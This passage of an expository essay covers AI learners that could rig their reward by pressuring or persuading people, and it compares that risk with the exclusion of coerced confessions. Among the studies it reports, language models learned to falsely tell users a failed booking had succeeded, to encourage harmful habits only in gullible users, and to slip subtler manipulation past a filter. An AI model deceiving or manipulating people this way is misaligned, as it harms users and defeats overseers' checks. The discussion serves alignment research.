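*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* discusses a defence of this approach by the researcher Rohin Shah, who points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes from the start that a true, unknown reward function exists. The post argues in reply that the machine still needs normative assumptions to identify that function.

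In the second row, the learner assumes that pressure sways only 20 percent of people who want to stay, when it sways all of them. It therefore concludes that someone who agrees under pressure is 83 percent likely to want to move, and it gains by forcing agreement from people who would have refused. *Learning and manipulating learning* similarly warns that a process that mixes Bayesian updating with approximation may be exploitable.

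A modelling error is more dangerous when the learner applies the pressure than when a relative does. A learner that searches for high-scoring behaviour will tend to find situations in which its own model gives forced answers too much weight, and then create those situations, whereas a relative does not choose threats to suit the learner's mistakes.

### Pressing someone so that her answer will not count

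Discarding every pressured statement removes the reward for extracting one. If the learner forces the woman to agree, its belief stays at 50 percent, as if she had said nothing. But the rule also lets the learner use pressure to get unwelcome answers discarded.

1. If the learner expects her to say that she wants to move, it asks gently, hears the answer and scores 10.
2. If it expects her to say that she wants to stay, asking gently would leave it with a goal worth only 4.
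3. If it threatens her first, the rule discards whatever she says. Its belief stays at 50 percent, so it values moving her at half of 10, or 5.

The learner therefore threatens her whenever it expects her to refuse. By its own measure it gains 1 each time, but it moves a woman who wanted to stay. Its average belief that she wants to move rises to 75 percent, because it counts only the answers that favor moving.

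The learner can do better by threatening her even if its predictions are imperfect. Suppose that they are right with probability a. When the learner expects a refusal, asking gently is worth 4a + 10(1 − a), or 10 − 6a. Threatening her is worth 5, so the learner does better to threaten her if a is above five sixths, or about 83 percent.

A stricter exclusionary rule can make this tactic easier. If only a serious threat disqualifies an answer, the learner has to cause real distress, and may lose more by doing so than it gains. If the faintest hint of a reward is enough, as in the 1784 English ruling on "the slightest hope of mercy", the learner can discard an answer while losing almost nothing. The tactic is less of a threat to courts because a suspect can usually still testify at trial after an earlier statement is excluded.

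Armstrong and colleagues found a similar evasion in a simulation. A machine on a small grid could collect money, ask either parent for career advice, or fetch a stethoscope. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the machine's rule kept the two careers equally likely until it asked. The machine collected the money without asking either parent. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the doctor reward function, where it could have scored 0.9.

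One possible fix is to treat the pressure as evidence. The learner presses only people it expects to refuse to move, so an overseer who knows this can infer from a threat that the woman wants to stay. But if staying were the easier option for the learner, it would press the people who wanted to move. The fix therefore works only if the overseer knows which answer the learner was trying to avoid.

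### What she would have said beforehand

Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general solution, which they illustrate with an envelope. If a machine must obey a goal that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot rig the goal. If it must obey whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it must obey what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, it again cannot rig the goal. It can still write a goal and put it in the envelope, but that goal is no evidence of what someone else would have written.

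The method replaces the history that the machine produces with the histories that would have followed from a default policy, which the designers fix beforehand:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The machine's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable.

For the woman, the default could be a gentle question in private before the learner does anything else. Suppose the learner is 90 percent sure she would then say she wants to stay. If it threatens her, it can no longer treat the two wishes as equally likely, because its prediction is evidence of what she would have said. It can then expect 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. If it asks gently, it finds out for certain and can expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10, or 4.6. With this default, the learner loses information by threatening her and gains nothing.

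In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary machine asked the father because he was closer. Its score averaged 5.2 by its own measure but 2.45 by the mother's answers. The counterfactual machine walked to the mother and averaged 5.0. But the designers had stipulated that the mother was right, so this comparison shows that the method follows its default without testing whether the default is a good one.

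The method first requires choosing a default. If the son would have been in the room during the default conversation, the counterfactual answer is also given under pressure, because the rule removes only the learner's influence.

The learner must also estimate what the woman would have said without pressure, which requires a good causal model of her. Asking her before there is any pressure and recording her answer avoids most of this difficulty. Even then, designers have to define terms such as "asking" precisely enough for a machine to apply them.

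The rule's most serious drawback is that it leaves little room for correction. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who fix the rule in advance avoid the commitment problem that judges face, but they also lock in their mistakes. If the woman visits the nursing home and sincerely changes her mind, her new view won't count under a rule tied to her earlier answer.

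### Giving no credit for one kind of effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the counterfactual rule as a special case of a broader method. Designers first identify a "delicate" part of the environment, such as political beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. They then train the machine to pursue only effects on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action.

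In their illustration, a machine is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the learner scores every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the learner takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the learner takes the short way.

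The learner can therefore take account of a change without having any reason to cause it. If the method were applied to the woman's state of mind, the learner could take account of what she said after a threat but would get no reward for any change that its own threat produced. Courts cannot easily use a statement while removing the incentive to obtain it by pressure, but a learner's designers can, because they set its reward directly.

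The method also addresses the objection about smiling, but it has a drawback. If the designers treat the teacher's mood as delicate, the learner gains nothing by drugging the teacher, but it also gains nothing by telling the teacher a good joke.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments alone cannot identify these effects when they extend over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They note that the delicate part must be stable too, meaning that actions with no manipulative purpose are unlikely to damage it.

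The second experiment shows why stability matters. In a simulated recommendation service, users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The path-specific method slowed this drift in their preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A system can therefore still influence people after its motive to do so is removed, just as Detective Trainum fed his suspect details of the crime without wanting to.

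### When influence changes the values themselves

So far the woman's wish has stayed the same, whatever she said. But a learner might describe the nursing home so attractively that she comes to want to move. Her agreement would then be sincere, and even a learner with a perfect model of pressure would conclude that she wants to move. It is an open question whether the learner should act on the new wish or the old one.

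*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates being shown this content at −100, but once converted he rates it at 100 each time. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the first would never want the content and the second always would.

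Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose values can change.

| Notion | Values that judge each outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Permits any influence that the person later endorses |
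| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock in early values and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current values, with any change to their natural course forbidden | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Current values, looking only one step ahead | Limits the system and still permits clickbait |
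| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Requires a contested choice |
| ParetoUD | All the values the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The counterfactual rule is closest to natural shifts reward if the learner keeps estimating what the person would have wanted without its influence, and to initial reward if it relies on a single early answer. Either version can still push someone towards an outcome they come to hate. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves his initial values encourages him, and he becomes a poet and dislikes it.

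In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy that counts as best and satisfies a ban on all influence. The ban is a bigger problem for a learner, because asking a question can influence the answer, as it did in the 1950 survey about journalists. If all influence disqualified a statement, a learner would have to discard the reply to every question it asked and would have nothing left to learn from.

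Someone therefore has to decide which influences are acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine this. The numbers that describe Bob could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story this way, without changing the model, can make the same influence look desirable. Judges face a similar choice when they ask whether police overbore a suspect's will, though they can assume that the suspect's guilt did not change during the interrogation.

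### Training on feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can teach a language model to manipulate the people who rate it. They started with models already trained to be safe and rewarded them for a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

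In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only 2 percent of the users were gullible enough to reward it for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encouraged harmful habits only in them, and treated the rest appropriately. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers then tried a form of exclusion. They used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, so that the first could not learn from feedback it had gained through harmful behaviour. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed this subtler form of manipulation.

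Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they designed the settings so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their results show that ordinary training can produce such tactics when feedback rewards them, but they don't measure how often real feedback does so. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

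### How far conversation moves people

Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much influence a learner could have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters.

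The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI systems can supply. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, so a learner could not find out by asking people whether it had misled them.

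The AI system also influenced how much of a £1 bonus people donated to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, it increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A learner that recorded people's views straight after persuading them would therefore treat a mostly temporary change as a settled opinion. Waiting and asking again would remove much of this error, though by then some people may have forgotten good reasons as well as bad ones.

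Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of persuasive conversations that people had agreed to have. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied hidden persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

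Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden persuasion had a small effect partly because 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the message, but even those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. They may also have noticed the persuasion, because the whole group assigned to it rated the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did and was less inclined to keep using it.

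These results suggest that a chatbot cannot easily change people's political views in passing. They are less reassuring about a learner that asks people directly about their wishes, since it does not have to wait for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction, whereas the models in Williams and colleagues' study learned from feedback which tactics worked and on whom.

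An average effect can also hide that kind of targeting. If a learner moved 2 percent of its users by one standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error in the eight-week experiment was 0.018, so a comparison of averages would probably have missed it.
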